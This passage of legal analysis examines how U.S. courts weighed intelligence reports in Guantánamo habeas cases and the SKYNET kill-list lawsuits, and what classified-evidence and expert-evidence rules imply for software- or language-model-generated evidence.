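Eight days after *Boumediene*, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the first time on whether a tribunal had decided a case correctly. Garland (2008) wrote the opinion in *Parhat v. Gates* for all three judges. Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur, had left China in May 2001 and reached a Uighur camp in Afghanistan. American air strikes destroyed the camp that October, and he fled to Pakistan. Villagers there handed him to officials, who passed him on to the American military.

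Nobody claimed that Parhat belonged to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, or that he had fought the United States. The case against him required all three of the tribunal's conclusions: that he was affiliated with the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, because one of its leaders ran the camp where he had learned to handle a rifle and a pistol; that the group was associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban; and that it was fighting the United States or its partners.

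The evidence for Parhat's affiliation came mostly from him and other detainees, so the judges knew its source, and they did not decide whether it was enough. The claims about the group depended mainly on four classified documents, one from the State Department and three from the Defense Department. The analysts who wrote them used words like "reportedly" and "suspected of", and almost never said who had reported or suspected these things. They attached neither the underlying reports nor any assessment of their reliability.

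The tribunal's officers seem to have been uneasy. They called Parhat's affiliation "apparent", noted that no source document showed what the group had done against American interests, and described him as "an attractive candidate for release". They had outside information to check the documents against on two points, and both times they doubted the documents. They had no such information for most of the other points.

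The court held that the tribunal and the reviewing judges must both be able to assess whether the evidence is reliable. Otherwise, the detainee has no practical way to rebut a presumption he is entitled to rebut. Garland pointed out that this mattered in Parhat's case because Parhat had offered substantial support for his claim that several key statements came from the Chinese government, which was not a neutral source on Uighurs.

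The government replied that the two departments would not have put unreliable statements into intelligence documents. Garland thought this came close to saying that judges must accept whatever the government tells them. The court also did not know whether the departments themselves acted on such documents without first asking for the supporting material. An agency would be making much the same argument if it defended a program's output by saying that it would not have bought a bad program.

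The judges did not demand the raw intelligence in every case. The government could show it to the detainee's security-cleared lawyers, show it only to the court and tribunal if the source was very sensitive, or supply a less classified summary. Garland also mentioned search warrants, which judges may grant on an unnamed informant's tip if other information gives them good reason to believe it. These methods all address secret sources, and none of them would explain a score from an opaque model.

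### Repetition mistaken for corroboration

The government also argued that some of the statements were reliable because they appeared in at least three documents. Garland answered by citing Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, in which a character insists that anything he says three times is true. Many of the statements had identical wording, which suggested that later analysts had copied earlier ones and that all of the statements might come from one source. Some might have begun as detainees' guesses and come to be treated as fact as report writers repeated them.

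Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a group has taken al-Qaeda's money, and that an informant is three times as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 25 per cent. Three reports from informants who have no contact with each other raise it to 75 per cent. If three documents repeat a single informant's report, the probability stays at 25 per cent, even if different departments issued them.

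*Parhat* concerned people copying from people, but software could create the same problem. In the invented wedding call, an operator entered the phone owner's name although his brother was speaking. Because of that entry, one program matches the owner to a watchlist, another raises his risk score, and a third writes a paragraph about his contacts. The file now seems to hold three findings against him, but all of them depend on one mistake about who was on the phone.

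The judges in *Parhat* suspected that the reports might share a source because their wording was identical. A watchlist match, a number and a paragraph can all come from the same entry without sharing any wording, and a language model asked twice about that entry will probably phrase its answer differently each time. To notice the shared source, a judge would need a provenance record, a log that traces each statement to its source.

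### Weighing weak evidence together

Two years later the D.C. Circuit dealt with the opposite mistake, discarding evidence one piece at a time. In *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, Randolph (2010) overturned a district judge's order to release Mohammed Al-Adahi, a Yemeni security guard who had travelled to Afghanistan in July 2001. His sister was marrying an associate of Osama bin Laden. Al-Adahi met bin Laden twice, stayed at a guesthouse that al-Qaeda used for recruits, and spent seven to ten days at its Al Farouq training camp, which he said expelled him for smoking.

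The district judge had considered these facts one at a time, found that none was enough to prove membership of al-Qaeda, and concluded that there was no reliable evidence of it. Randolph called this a failure to understand conditional probability, which is how likely one thing is given that another is true. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician John Allen Paulos, a person picked at random from a phone book is unlikely to weigh more than 250 pounds, but the chance is considerably higher if the person is over six feet four.

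The opinion's best illustration is Al-Adahi's Casio watch, a model the military had linked to al-Qaeda. The district judge set this evidence aside because such watches were common even in Afghanistan. Randolph agreed that the watch did not link every wearer in Afghanistan to al-Qaeda, but Al-Adahi had also met bin Laden, stayed at the guesthouse and trained at the camp. The watch should still count only to the extent that al-Qaeda's members wore that model more often than other men with a similar history, and Randolph gave no figures for either group.

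The ruling is right about probability, and it does not contradict *Parhat*. Its rule for combining facts applies only after the judge has established them. Al-Adahi admitted the meetings, the guesthouse and the camp, so the dispute was mostly about what those facts meant. With a file of anonymous reports, the judge would first have to ask, as in *Parhat*, whether the reliability of each report can be assessed.

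Trial judges had nevertheless been wary of this kind of reasoning. Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0*, a study of the Guantánamo cases, describes how some of them reacted against a "mosaic" theory, under which the government could meet its burden with an array of intelligence data, and how sharply the appeals court answered them. Lawyers for another detainee, Ravil Mingazov, raised the objection when they asked the full appeals court to reconsider. "Unreliable evidence does not become reliable just because there is more of it," wrote Thompson, Wilner and Koslowe (2016) in *Petition to Hear and Decide Appeal En Banc*. That is correct about three reports that share a source, but it is too broad as a general rule, because three shaky witnesses who have never met are better evidence than one. A judge who can't see the sources can't tell whether the reports are independent.

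A risk score already combines many weak facts, so *Al-Adahi* might seem to support using one, provided that the judge does not count the score's inputs again, as the analyst did with the wedding call.

### Latif: the man who spoke and the official who wrote it down

In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), Judges Brown, Henderson and Tatel split two to one over a single interview report. The Pakistani military had seized Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, near the Afghan border in late 2001. According to the report, he told his interrogators that a man called Ibrahim had recruited him for jihad, and that the Taliban had given him weapons training and posted him to the front line north of Kabul. Latif replied that the officials had misunderstood him or confused him with somebody else. He said he had gone abroad for treatment of a head injury from a 1994 car accident, and that Ibrahim was a charity worker who had promised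 to help.

Everyone agreed that Latif's detention was lawful if the report was accurate. The district judge was not persuaded that it was, and ordered his release. Nothing corroborated the incriminating parts, there were signs of careless recording, and Latif's story was plausible, especially because he had been carrying medical papers when the Pakistanis caught him.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown, with Judge Karen Henderson agreeing, set that order aside and sent the case back. Brown wrote that the district judge should have applied the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials kept records properly unless someone shows otherwise. She distinguished the source of an intelligence report from the official who records or summarises what the source said, and applied the presumption only to the official. If an official records that an informant accused a man of running a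 training camp, the court presumes that the informant made the accusation but can still find that the informant lied.

Presuming that an official recorded a statement correctly has a modest effect when the statement is a third party's accusation. But here the source was Latif himself, and the recorded words amounted to a confession, so the presumption left little to argue about. Brown maintained that it did not settle even this case, but also held that a merely plausible story could not overcome it and that the judge had to find Latif credible.

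Brown based the presumption on respect between the branches of government rather than knowledge of how the office in question works. Brown argued that courts have no special skill in judging wartime records and that they accept a foreign government's tax receipt without knowing how its clerks produce one. Brown also thought the officials had every reason to be accurate, because they wanted intelligence that would prevent attacks and did not expect anyone to use the report in court. The majority did not decide how much evidence a detainee needs to rebut the presumption.

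Judge David Tatel dissented. He argued that courts presume regularity for tax receipts, delivered mail and court records because the process behind them is generally reliable, since it is open to inspection and often familiar. Latif's report was produced in the confusion of a war by "a clandestine method that we know almost nothing about". Tatel quoted the same district judge's account, from another case, of how such reports are made. The interpreter has to understand the question and translate it, and the detainee has to understand the translation. The interpreter then has to understand the answer and translate it into English, and the interrogator has to understand that translation, take accurate notes and later summarise them correctly. The district judge had added that errors in the finished reports are usually impossible to detect.

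Courts sometimes detected such errors. Because of a typing error in an interrogation report, the government insisted for more than three years that a detainee named Al Mutairi had manned an anti-aircraft weapon in Afghanistan. In another case, officials put wrong dates into three reports after confusing the Western and Islamic calendars. Tatel wanted judges to examine each report, as the district judges had been doing, rather than presume it false. He also wanted them to accept without much argument that a document was at least a genuine interrogation summary.

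Brown and Tatel also disagreed about the report's text. It mentions a trip to Jordan to treat an injured hand, apparently a friend's, but medical records show that Latif went there with an injured head. Brown treated this as a trivial mistake. Tatel compared the process to the game of telephone, in which a whispered phrase changes as it passes along a line, and Brown replied that a good game needs more than four players. Tatel showed how such changes could have turned three religious teachers, whom Latif later named, into three Taliban fighters with nearly the same names.

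Brown is right that misheard names do not explain how an account of a medical trip came to include weapons training. The majority's other support is weaker than it looks. The report gets Latif's home village and mother's name right, which shows that the official was writing about the right man and could record simple facts, but shows much less about the parts that Latif disputed.

By the time of the appeal, the government said it had found the notes behind the report and that they confirmed it. The notes would have been better evidence than a presumption, since a judge could have compared them with the report. But the judge could not have used them to detect an interpreter's mistake, because the note-taker would have written down what the interpreter said.

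The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2012. Common Dreams' *Imprisonment without End at Guantanamo* (2012), an opinion piece, complained that the courts now presumed intelligence reports were accurate no matter how officials had prepared them. The complaint omits Brown's distinction between recording a statement and vouching for it, but it fairly describes Latif's own position. Latif died at Guantánamo that September.

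### How often detainees won

The lawyers who filed for Mingazov blamed these rulings and two others for closing off habeas corpus at Guantánamo. By Thompson and colleagues' count, district judges granted 38 of the first 53 petitions, but from July 2010 to March 2016 they granted none that the government contested. These figures come from a litigant's side, as Mingazov had won in 2010 and was defending that victory on appeal.

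The nearest thing to an independent count is *No Hearing Habeas* (2012), an academic study by Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues, though even its lead author also represented detainees. The Center for Constitutional Rights, an advocacy group, published a tally in its *Guantanamo Habeas Scorecard* (2010) shortly before *Al-Adahi* and updated it in May 2012. Subtracting the earlier tally from the later one gives the results in between.

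| Count | Petitions granted earlier | Petitions granted later |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 38 of 53 (72%) | No contested petition, to March 2016 |
| Denbeaux and colleagues | 20 of 34 (59%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Center for Constitutional Rights | 36 of 50 (72%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |

The earlier rates probably differ because of the Uighurs. In October 2008 a district judge ordered the release of 17 of them together, after the government had stopped calling them enemy combatants, and the Center lists each one separately. Without them its early figure becomes 19 of 33, or 58 per cent, which is close to the academic count. The only later win in the academic count is that of Latif, who won eight days after *Al-Adahi* but lost on appeal. *Updated*, a list of the results by the journalist Worthington, shows the government winning all eleven petitions since July 2010.

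Counting allegations instead of people gives a finer measure. District judges rejected 34 of the government's 85 main allegations (40 per cent) before *Al-Adahi* and 4 of 29 (14 per cent) afterwards, according to Seton Hall Law, which published the academic study.

None of these counts comes from a neutral body, but a hostile reviewer accepted the main finding. The reviewer, writing at Lawfare, a website on national security law, said that the importance of *Al-Adahi* had been obvious from the day of the ruling, and that the study assumed its effect was bad without showing it. That criticism is fair, because a lower success rate could mean that judges had begun to approve bad detentions, or that they had stopped releasing men who belonged to al-Qaeda. The later petitions may also have been weaker. But the presumption of regularity cannot explain most of the fall, because detainees' success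 rate had collapsed well before the court decided *Latif* in October 2011.

Winning a habeas case did not always lead to release. By Worthington's later tally, *Guantánamo Habeas Results*, 31 of the 38 winners had left Guantánamo by December 2013, when the last three Uighurs departed more than five years after winning. Six other winners had lost on appeal.

The D.C. Circuit held in 2020 that detainees are entitled to the procedures that meaningful review requires, but it upheld Ali's detention, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Ali v. Trump* (2020). In *Abdulsalam Ali Al-Hela v. Joseph Biden* (2023), another detainee argued that the trial judge's evidentiary rulings had denied him a meaningful chance to challenge his detention, and he also lost.

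### If software had written the report

The judges in *Latif* did not discuss software, so what follows is inference from their reasoning. Suppose that a program had translated Latif's answers and a language model had condensed them into the report. This would add a step between Latif and the official who filed the report, and it is unclear where Brown's distinction would place that step. The presumption is that public officers do their duty, so it could cover an officer who ran the approved program on the right recording, or an interpreter who checked the translation against the recording. If nobody checked, the program may have got the words wrong even if the officer did everything properly.

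A government lawyer could reasonably respond that the D.C. Circuit already holds that translation does not add another layer of hearsay to an interrogation report, and that it could treat a translating program the same way. The lawyer could also argue that, on Brown's account, the presumption never depended on judges understanding how an office makes its records.

Tatel argued against the presumption, but his reasoning offers a better argument for extending it. He wanted a process that courts have grounds to trust. An agency can test a program on thousands of recordings with known contents, log which version handled each file, and rerun the program on the same audio years later. Nobody can run those checks on an interpreter who was working tired near the Afghan border in 2001. If the agency gave the court test results for the right dialect and similar recording quality, the judge would know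 more about the program than the *Latif* judges knew about the people who produced their report.

A translation program with good average results can still make mistakes in an individual document. If a program translates 98 per cent of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, an interview of fifty sentences has only about a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, and the test results don't show which sentences are wrong. A program's errors are also unlikely to be independent from one file to the next. An interpreter who misunderstands a dialect word affects only the interviews they attended, but a program could make the same mistake in every file, and the files would then appear to corroborate each other.

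Using a language model would also undermine one of Brown's main reasons for believing the report. Brown found it almost inconceivable that slips by a translator or note-taker could have produced such a detailed and coherent story of recruitment, training and combat. That reasoning is sensible for human mishearing, which tends to leave gaps and nonsense. But language models can produce fluent, specific and consistent text that is false, so detail and coherence would be much weaker evidence that the man had said it.

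A detainee could best rebut a machine translation by having an interpreter listen to the recording, but American courts have not insisted on originals. Tatel recalls *Barhoumi v. Obama*, a 2010 case in which the government produced a translated diary without the Arabic text or any information about the translator's qualifications. The D.C. Circuit called the detainee's objection "troubling" but let the lower court rely on the translation. The recording matters more when software does the translating, because there is no interpreter to call as a witness. If the army has kept the recording, the judge can have an interpreter check the translation against it and hardly needs a presumption. If the army has deleted it, the detainee faces the kind of presumption that Garland warned about in *Parhat*, which he is legally allowed to rebut but has no means of rebutting.

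## The SKYNET lawsuits: a court that could not see the evidence at all

The court in the SKYNET lawsuits could not see the evidence at all, whereas the Guantánamo judges could at least read the reports whose sources they doubted. In March 2017 two journalists, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued in a civilian court in Washington. They believed that American agencies had analysed their communications and travel, mistaken them for terrorists and put them on a list of people to be killed, which they called the Kill List. The government would not admit to having made the decision they asked the court to review. The litigation lasted until November 2021, and no judge ruled on whether such an analysis existed or was right.

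Zaidan had unusually good evidence for part of his claim. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, had given journalists slides about SKYNET, an NSA program that searched phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers. The Intercept (2015) reported that one slide showed Zaidan's name and photograph.

### What the slides show

SKYNET used phone metadata, such as which phones called each other, when and from where, rather than the content of calls. According to one presentation, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the records came in bulk from major Pakistani telecoms companies. Analysts could search for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, or whose phones only received calls.

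Another presentation, dated June 2012 and also published by The Intercept, as *SKYNET* (2015), describes a machine-learning experiment. The analysts started with a few phones used by couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and looked for others that were used in similar ways. They searched about 55 million "selectors" that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. A selector is an identifier such as a phone number, so one person could have several.

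The analysts described each phone by 80 features, such as its travel and daily routine. They first averaged the features of the known couriers' phones and looked for other phones close to that average. This worked badly, because catching half the couriers also meant flagging 20 per cent of everyone else. They then tried a random forest, a model in which many decision trees each put a phone through a series of yes-or-no questions and vote on the answer. An engineer can follow one tree, but a score that combines hundreds of them is much harder to explain.

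The analysts had only seven known pairs of phone number and SIM card for testing the forest. They hid one pair at a time, trained the forest on the others, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden pair from 100,000 random phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. The NSA slides give a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent, or 180 phones in 100,000, at a setting that missed half the couriers.

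With only seven cases, a detector that finds four could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. The test would also have been too easy if one courier had used two of the seven pairs, because the model would have trained on one of his phones before being tested on the other.

The analysts got more examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data cut the false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent. But the new examples were not necessarily confirmed couriers, and choosing them by their travel may have taught the model the analysts' own idea of how a courier moves. The model also did slightly worse than before on a measure of how near the top it ranked the known couriers.

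Finally, they ran the model on all 55 million selectors. The NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest scorers under surveillance, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The overlap is evidence that the model had found something, but it measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong. Not all the high scorers were al-Qaeda couriers. According to The Intercept, they included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

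Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, "probably" owned the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) goes further than the slide in saying that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of being a courier. The slide also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he denied, and notes that he worked for Al Jazeera.

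He already had a number in the government's database of suspected terrorists, so the suspicion probably came before SKYNET. His work could explain both the watchlist entry and his high score, though an analyst might have read the score as independent confirmation of the entry. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his recorded messages, and letters found in bin Laden's compound treat him as a journalist al-Qaeda felt comfortable dealing with. The model may have measured his movements accurately, since a reporter who meets militants travels much like a courier.

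### How many flags would be wrong

A judge would need to know roughly how many couriers exist, as well as how often the model errs, to work out how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose that 1,000 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers, and that the agency flags every phone above the threshold. It would then flag 500 of the couriers' phones and 0.18 per cent of the others, which is another 99,000. Only 500 of the 99,500 flags would be right, or about one in 200.

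The lower error rate improves this to about one in ten. The results are worse if there are fewer couriers, which seems likely because the analysts could find only seven pairs to start from.

| False-positive rate | Innocent phones flagged | Flags that are right, with 1,000 couriers | Flags that are right, with 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 2,000 |
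| 0.008% | 4,400 | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 90 |

*Forecasting in the light of Big Data* observes that a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. If a million emails are half spam and the filter catches half of the spam, it correctly removes 250,000 emails and wrongly removes only 40. The same rate gives far worse results in a search for couriers because they are so rare. Overlooking this is called the base rate fallacy, and *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) concludes that even extremely accurate mass screening is bound to produce many false positives.

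This arithmetic does not show that the NSA falsely accused 99,000 people. The slides cover only the 500 highest scores, not everyone above the threshold, and that group should contain a higher proportion of couriers. Even a flag that is right one time in ten raises the chance that a phone belongs to a courier from one in 55,000 to one in ten, which is enough to justify further investigation by an analyst but hardly a missile strike.

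### A lead or a target

Defenders of the program can say that it was only meant to help analysts decide what to examine. The presentation on travel patterns lists the courier models as one tool among several and ends with a "human in the loop" who evaluates the results and sets priorities. The American Civil Liberties Union's summary, *SKYNET* (2015), likewise lists "analytic triage" as the last of three stages. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results.

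Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* accepts that the United States probably did not choose targets from SKYNET alone, and that metadata was more likely one of several sources. On this view, the law has no particular reason to treat SKYNET differently from an informant, who can also be wrong, and what matters is how much weight officials give the result. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but his remark doesn't show how much weight officials gave any particular score.

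The reply is persuasive about SKYNET's intended use, much like the Israeli army's insistence that analysts independently check the people in Lavender. Evidence of what the analysts checked would reassure a court more. Just Security warns that associations between people could gradually replace evidence of what a person has done, although the law generally allows an attack on a civilian only while that person takes a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denies that customary law contains such a presumption.

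### Why Zaidan's case stopped and Kareem's went on

In June 2018, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the government's first motion to dismiss *Zaidan v. Trump*. Both plaintiffs had to show standing, meaning a real or imminent injury that the defendants had caused and a court could remedy. At this stage, the judge assumed their factual claims were true if they were plausible.

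The government objected that Zaidan could not rely on a classified document, even one anybody could find online. Collyer let him use it, but Zaidan had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked or approved for attack, so Collyer called his claim to be on the Kill List "mere speculation presented as a fact". His lawyers also cited a newspaper report about a "disposition matrix" that matched suspects to different outcomes. Collyer treated the report as hearsay, and it could also count against him, since the outcomes included capture as well as death.

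The argument that SKYNET only produces leads therefore also defeated Zaidan's claim. If a high score leads only to further checks, it is weak evidence that officials later decided to kill him. Zaidan, the only plaintiff with a document linking him to an algorithm, did not appeal, and his part in the case ended.

Kareem, an American citizen reporting from rebel-held Syria, had no such document. He had five narrow escapes between June and August 2016. Two strikes hit his office, one hit a place he had just left, one destroyed his crew's vehicle while he sat in another nearby, and a blast went off yards from his car. He said a drone had destroyed the vehicle with a Hellfire missile, a type the United States uses. Collyer thought it plausible that the United States had targeted him, which was enough for his case to continue.

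His connection to SKYNET was weaker. Middle East Eye's *US journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem files Supreme Court petition over 'kill list'* says his lawsuit suggested that the program might have led to the strikes. But the 2012 experiment excluded phones that had left Pakistan and Afghanistan, so it could not have picked out a phone in Syria, though a similar program might have.

Collyer also dismissed Kareem's claims that the listing was arbitrary or unlawful, because deciding them would have meant judging whether the listing was justified. American courts treat some such choices as political questions for the president and Congress. The published procedure for approving targets did not help, because it set out who had to agree but gave no test that a court could apply. Kareem was left with constitutional claims, chiefly that he deserved notice and a hearing before his government tried to kill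 him. If he had won, the court might have ordered officials to consider his evidence, but it would not have decided for itself whether an algorithm had classified him correctly.

### The state secrets privilege

The two sides spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to read a written statement from Kareem in case it had decided to target him or was considering it. Kareem declined and asked to see the government's information first so that he could rebut it. His request was reasonable, because a man who does not know whether the problem is a phone call, a journey or a mistaken identity can only assert his innocence in general terms. Still, a statement about his job and his contacts might have corrected a simple mistake.

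In January 2019 the government invoked the state secrets privilege. The Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* (2022) describes it as a judge-made rule that protects sensitive national security information from disclosure in civil lawsuits. The head of the responsible department must personally review the information and formally claim the privilege. The judge then asks whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security, and whether the case can continue without the information. A litigant who strongly needs the information can expect the judge to examine the claim more closely, but once the judge accepts the claim, no level of need can overcome it.

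The acting defence secretary and the director of national intelligence gave Collyer public and classified statements. They argued that telling people whether they were targets would help them evade attack or capture, and that revealing whether the government held information about Kareem could expose how it had obtained that information. They said disclosure could also hinder operations in Syria.

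In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Bilal Abdul Kareem in Support of the Respondents*, filed in another man's case, Kareem (2021) replied that warning him made no difference, since he had sued precisely because he thought he was a target. This answers the argument about evasion well, but the argument about sources less well. The government also has a reason to refuse everybody, because if it told innocent people that they were not on the list, anyone who then received no answer could guess that they were on it.

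Kareem's counter-proposal avoided most of this difficulty. He asked the court to follow the procedures that criminal courts use for classified evidence, so that only the judge and security-cleared lawyers would see the material. Collyer, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, refused in her September 2019 ruling in *Kareem v. Haspel*. She explained that the government can protect a secret by dropping the charges when it prosecutes someone, but cannot do that when it is sued. Had the United States charged Kareem with terrorism, it would have had to disclose any secret material to his defence, under protection, or abandon the case, so he would have had more access to the evidence as a defendant than he had when suing to prevent his own killing.

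The explanation fits the precedents, but security-cleared lawyers read classified evidence in Guantánamo habeas cases, which are also civil. In those cases the government holds the prisoner and has to justify the detention, whereas Kareem was free and first had to prove that the government had done anything to him.

Kareem could not prove his claim without the secret information, so Collyer dismissed the case. She wrote that any remedy would have to come from Congress. The opinion does not disclose whether she learned from the classified statements that Kareem was a target, or how anyone had selected him. The state secrets privilege does not require a judge to examine the underlying evidence, and Collyer's ruling did not require her to ask whether software was involved or how often it was wrong.

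### The appeal and the Supreme Court

At the appeal hearing in November 2020, Judge Patricia Millett asked the government's lawyer, Bradley Hinshelwood, to imagine that she was on the list and that her car kept blowing up in the United States. Hinshelwood accepted that the privilege would still prevent a court from deciding her case.

The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that argument. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Henderson (2021) wrote for a unanimous panel that Kareem had never had standing. Many forces were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo, and the Syrian government, which was known to target journalists, was more likely to be responsible. Kareem's lawyers had also backed away from the claim about the Hellfire missile, conceding that nobody could yet be certain what it was. Even if it was American, it hit a vehicle that Kareem was not in, and other people were nearby. If these allegations were enough,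 Henderson wrote, almost anyone with a phone and some contact with militants could sue after several explosions in a war zone.

Kareem objected that the judges had relied on reports about bombing at other times and places. His objection is partly fair, since the intense Syrian and Russian bombardment they cited began in September 2016, after all five strikes, but it does not supply the missing evidence that the United States had targeted him. The target of a secret strike will seldom have such evidence, yet under this ruling Kareem needs some before he can ask the government for more.

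The panel set aside the 2019 dismissal and ordered a new one for lack of standing, expressly leaving the state secrets privilege undecided. Farooq and Hooper, in *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit*, therefore wrongly report that the appeal court also relied on state secrets. Kareem petitioned the Supreme Court. Fletcher (2021), in *Waiver*, told the court in October that the government would not respond, and the justices denied the petition in November without giving reasons.

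Kareem's brief had supported Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo detainee seeking evidence from former CIA contractors. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Zubaydah*. A Cato Institute article criticizes this ruling and another that year for giving little guidance on the main disputes about the privilege, including when a judge may use it to dismiss a whole case, as Collyer had done.

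## American military trials: classified evidence and machine-generated evidence

Kareem could not make the government show its evidence, even to a judge. A defendant in a military trial has more protection, because the prosecution needs the judge's permission to withhold relevant secrets and can lose the case if it refuses to produce them. The United States tries its own service members by court-martial and some foreigners at Guantánamo by military commission. In both, the military judge can usually read the secret material before ruling on what the court may hear.

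A panel of service members, much like a jury, often decides guilt. The panel hears only the evidence the judge admits, which may be a summary instead of the original. Its members can therefore know less than the judge about the intelligence behind that evidence.

### Classified evidence in a court-martial

Military Rule of Evidence 505 sets the procedure, described here as it appeared in 2024 in the Manual for Courts-Martial's *Military Rules of Evidence*. Before the case goes to trial, the accused must ask the convening authority, the commander who decides whether to hold a trial, for any classified material. The commander can provide an edited document or a summary, or withhold everything if even those would damage national security. The accused can later raise objections with a judge.

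Once a judge has the case, the prosecution claims the privilege by filing a declaration from the head of the agency concerned, or someone acting for the head, about the damage disclosure could cause. The judge then decides whether the material would help a recognised defence, rebut the prosecution's case or affect the sentence, and whether it adds anything to what the accused already has. The accused does not receive material that fails this test.

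If it passes, the prosecution can still propose a substitute. It may delete the classified items, summarise the material, or offer a statement admitting the facts the material would tend to prove. When the prosecution asks for a private review, the judge must read the request and its supporting papers alone and may not show them to the accused. The judge must approve the substitute if it gives the accused "substantially the same ability to make a defense" as the original would. The accused cannot ask the judge to reconsider an order made after seeing only the prosecution's submission.

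A similar process governs what either side may use at trial, but the test is stricter. The information must be relevant and necessary to an element of the offence or to a defence. The judge holds a hearing, which is closed if an official with classification powers requests it. The prosecution must tell the accused what the hearing is about, but it may use a "generic category" to describe material the accused has never seen. Any substitute must meet the same standard as before.

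If no substitute is good enough and the government still objects to disclosure, the judge must make whatever order justice requires. The judge can strike a witness's testimony, declare a mistrial, decide the disputed issue against the government or dismiss charges. The government can avoid such an order by letting the accused disclose the information. If the government withholds relevant evidence from the judge, and continuing the trial without that evidence would materially prejudice the accused's rights, the judge must dismiss the related charges.

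A statement admitting facts works well when the classified information helps the accused. If a classified report places a sergeant in another city on the day of the crime, the government can admit that he was there, and he loses little by never reading the report. When the information is incriminating, such a statement works badly because it presents the accusation as fact without giving the accused the material he would need to dispute it.

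Rule 505 also requires that the accused receive any information the court admits into evidence. A court-martial therefore can't base a conviction on a file that only the judge has seen, whereas an Israeli military judge can approve a detention based on such a file. But if the court admits a summary, the accused is entitled only to the summary.

The judge has to decide what a defence lawyer could have done with papers that the lawyer has not seen. The rule helps somewhat by allowing either side to ask, for good cause, to speak to the judge alone. Defence lawyers could use that meeting to explain their theory of the case without revealing it to the prosecution, so the judge would at least know what to look for in the file.

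### Military commissions and the Removal Court

The Military Commissions Act (text on Justia) allows the same deletions, summaries and admissions, and the commissions' own Rule 505 implements them. The judge must let the prosecution request them ex parte as far as secrecy requires. A substitute used at trial must again leave the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" (statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site).

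Commissions keep a fuller record of these private sessions than courts-martial do. A court-martial judge may hold an ex parte discussion off the record, but should later note that it took place and, where appropriate, summarise its subject. If a commission judge grants the prosecution's request, the Act requires the commission to seal the entire presentation, including a verbatim transcript, and keep it for the appeal court, as Counsel Stack shows. The appeal judges can therefore see what the prosecution said about a program as well as what it filed.

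Congress modelled these provisions on the Classified Information Procedures Act, which has governed secret evidence in civilian criminal trials since 1980. Under that act, if the government blocks a judge's disclosure order, the judge must normally dismiss the case, and may impose a lesser penalty only if dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) lists the rights that such procedures can affect, including a public trial and the chance to confront witnesses. It also notes the prosecution's separate duty to hand over evidence that favours the defendant.

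The Alien Terrorist Removal Court, a civilian court, has a looser standard than a court-martial, where the government could not rely on evidence that the accused had not received in any form. Congress created the court in 1996 to deport foreigners suspected of terrorism, but it had no cases for thirty years. Its chief judge, Joan Ericksen, issued its first order on 16 July 2026, according to Vladeck (2026) in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case*. The judge reads the classified evidence alone and approves an unclassified summary if it is enough for the person to prepare a defence. If no adequate summary is possible, the case normally ends. It can continue without one if the judge finds that the person's presence in the country and the summary would each risk serious and irreparable harm, or somebody's death or serious injury. A permanent resident then gets a security-cleared lawyer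 who may see the evidence but not share it. Lee (2026) argues in *Dangerous Warning Signs from the First-Ever ATRC Case* that the first case shows the court is a danger to democratic rights.

### How judges test expert evidence

A judge who can read every classified page may still be unable to tell whether a program's conclusion is sound. Courts-martial assess human experts under Military Rule 702, which follows the federal rule of the same number. The witness must have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The testimony must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the witness has applied reliably to the case.

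Courts judge reliability using the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. No single factor is decisive. Courts consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it in print, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

A classified program does badly on several of them because outside scientists cannot review it or come to accept it. That leaves testing and error rates, but the agency that built the program may be the only body that has tested it or measured its error rate, perhaps on as few known cases as the NSA had for SKYNET.

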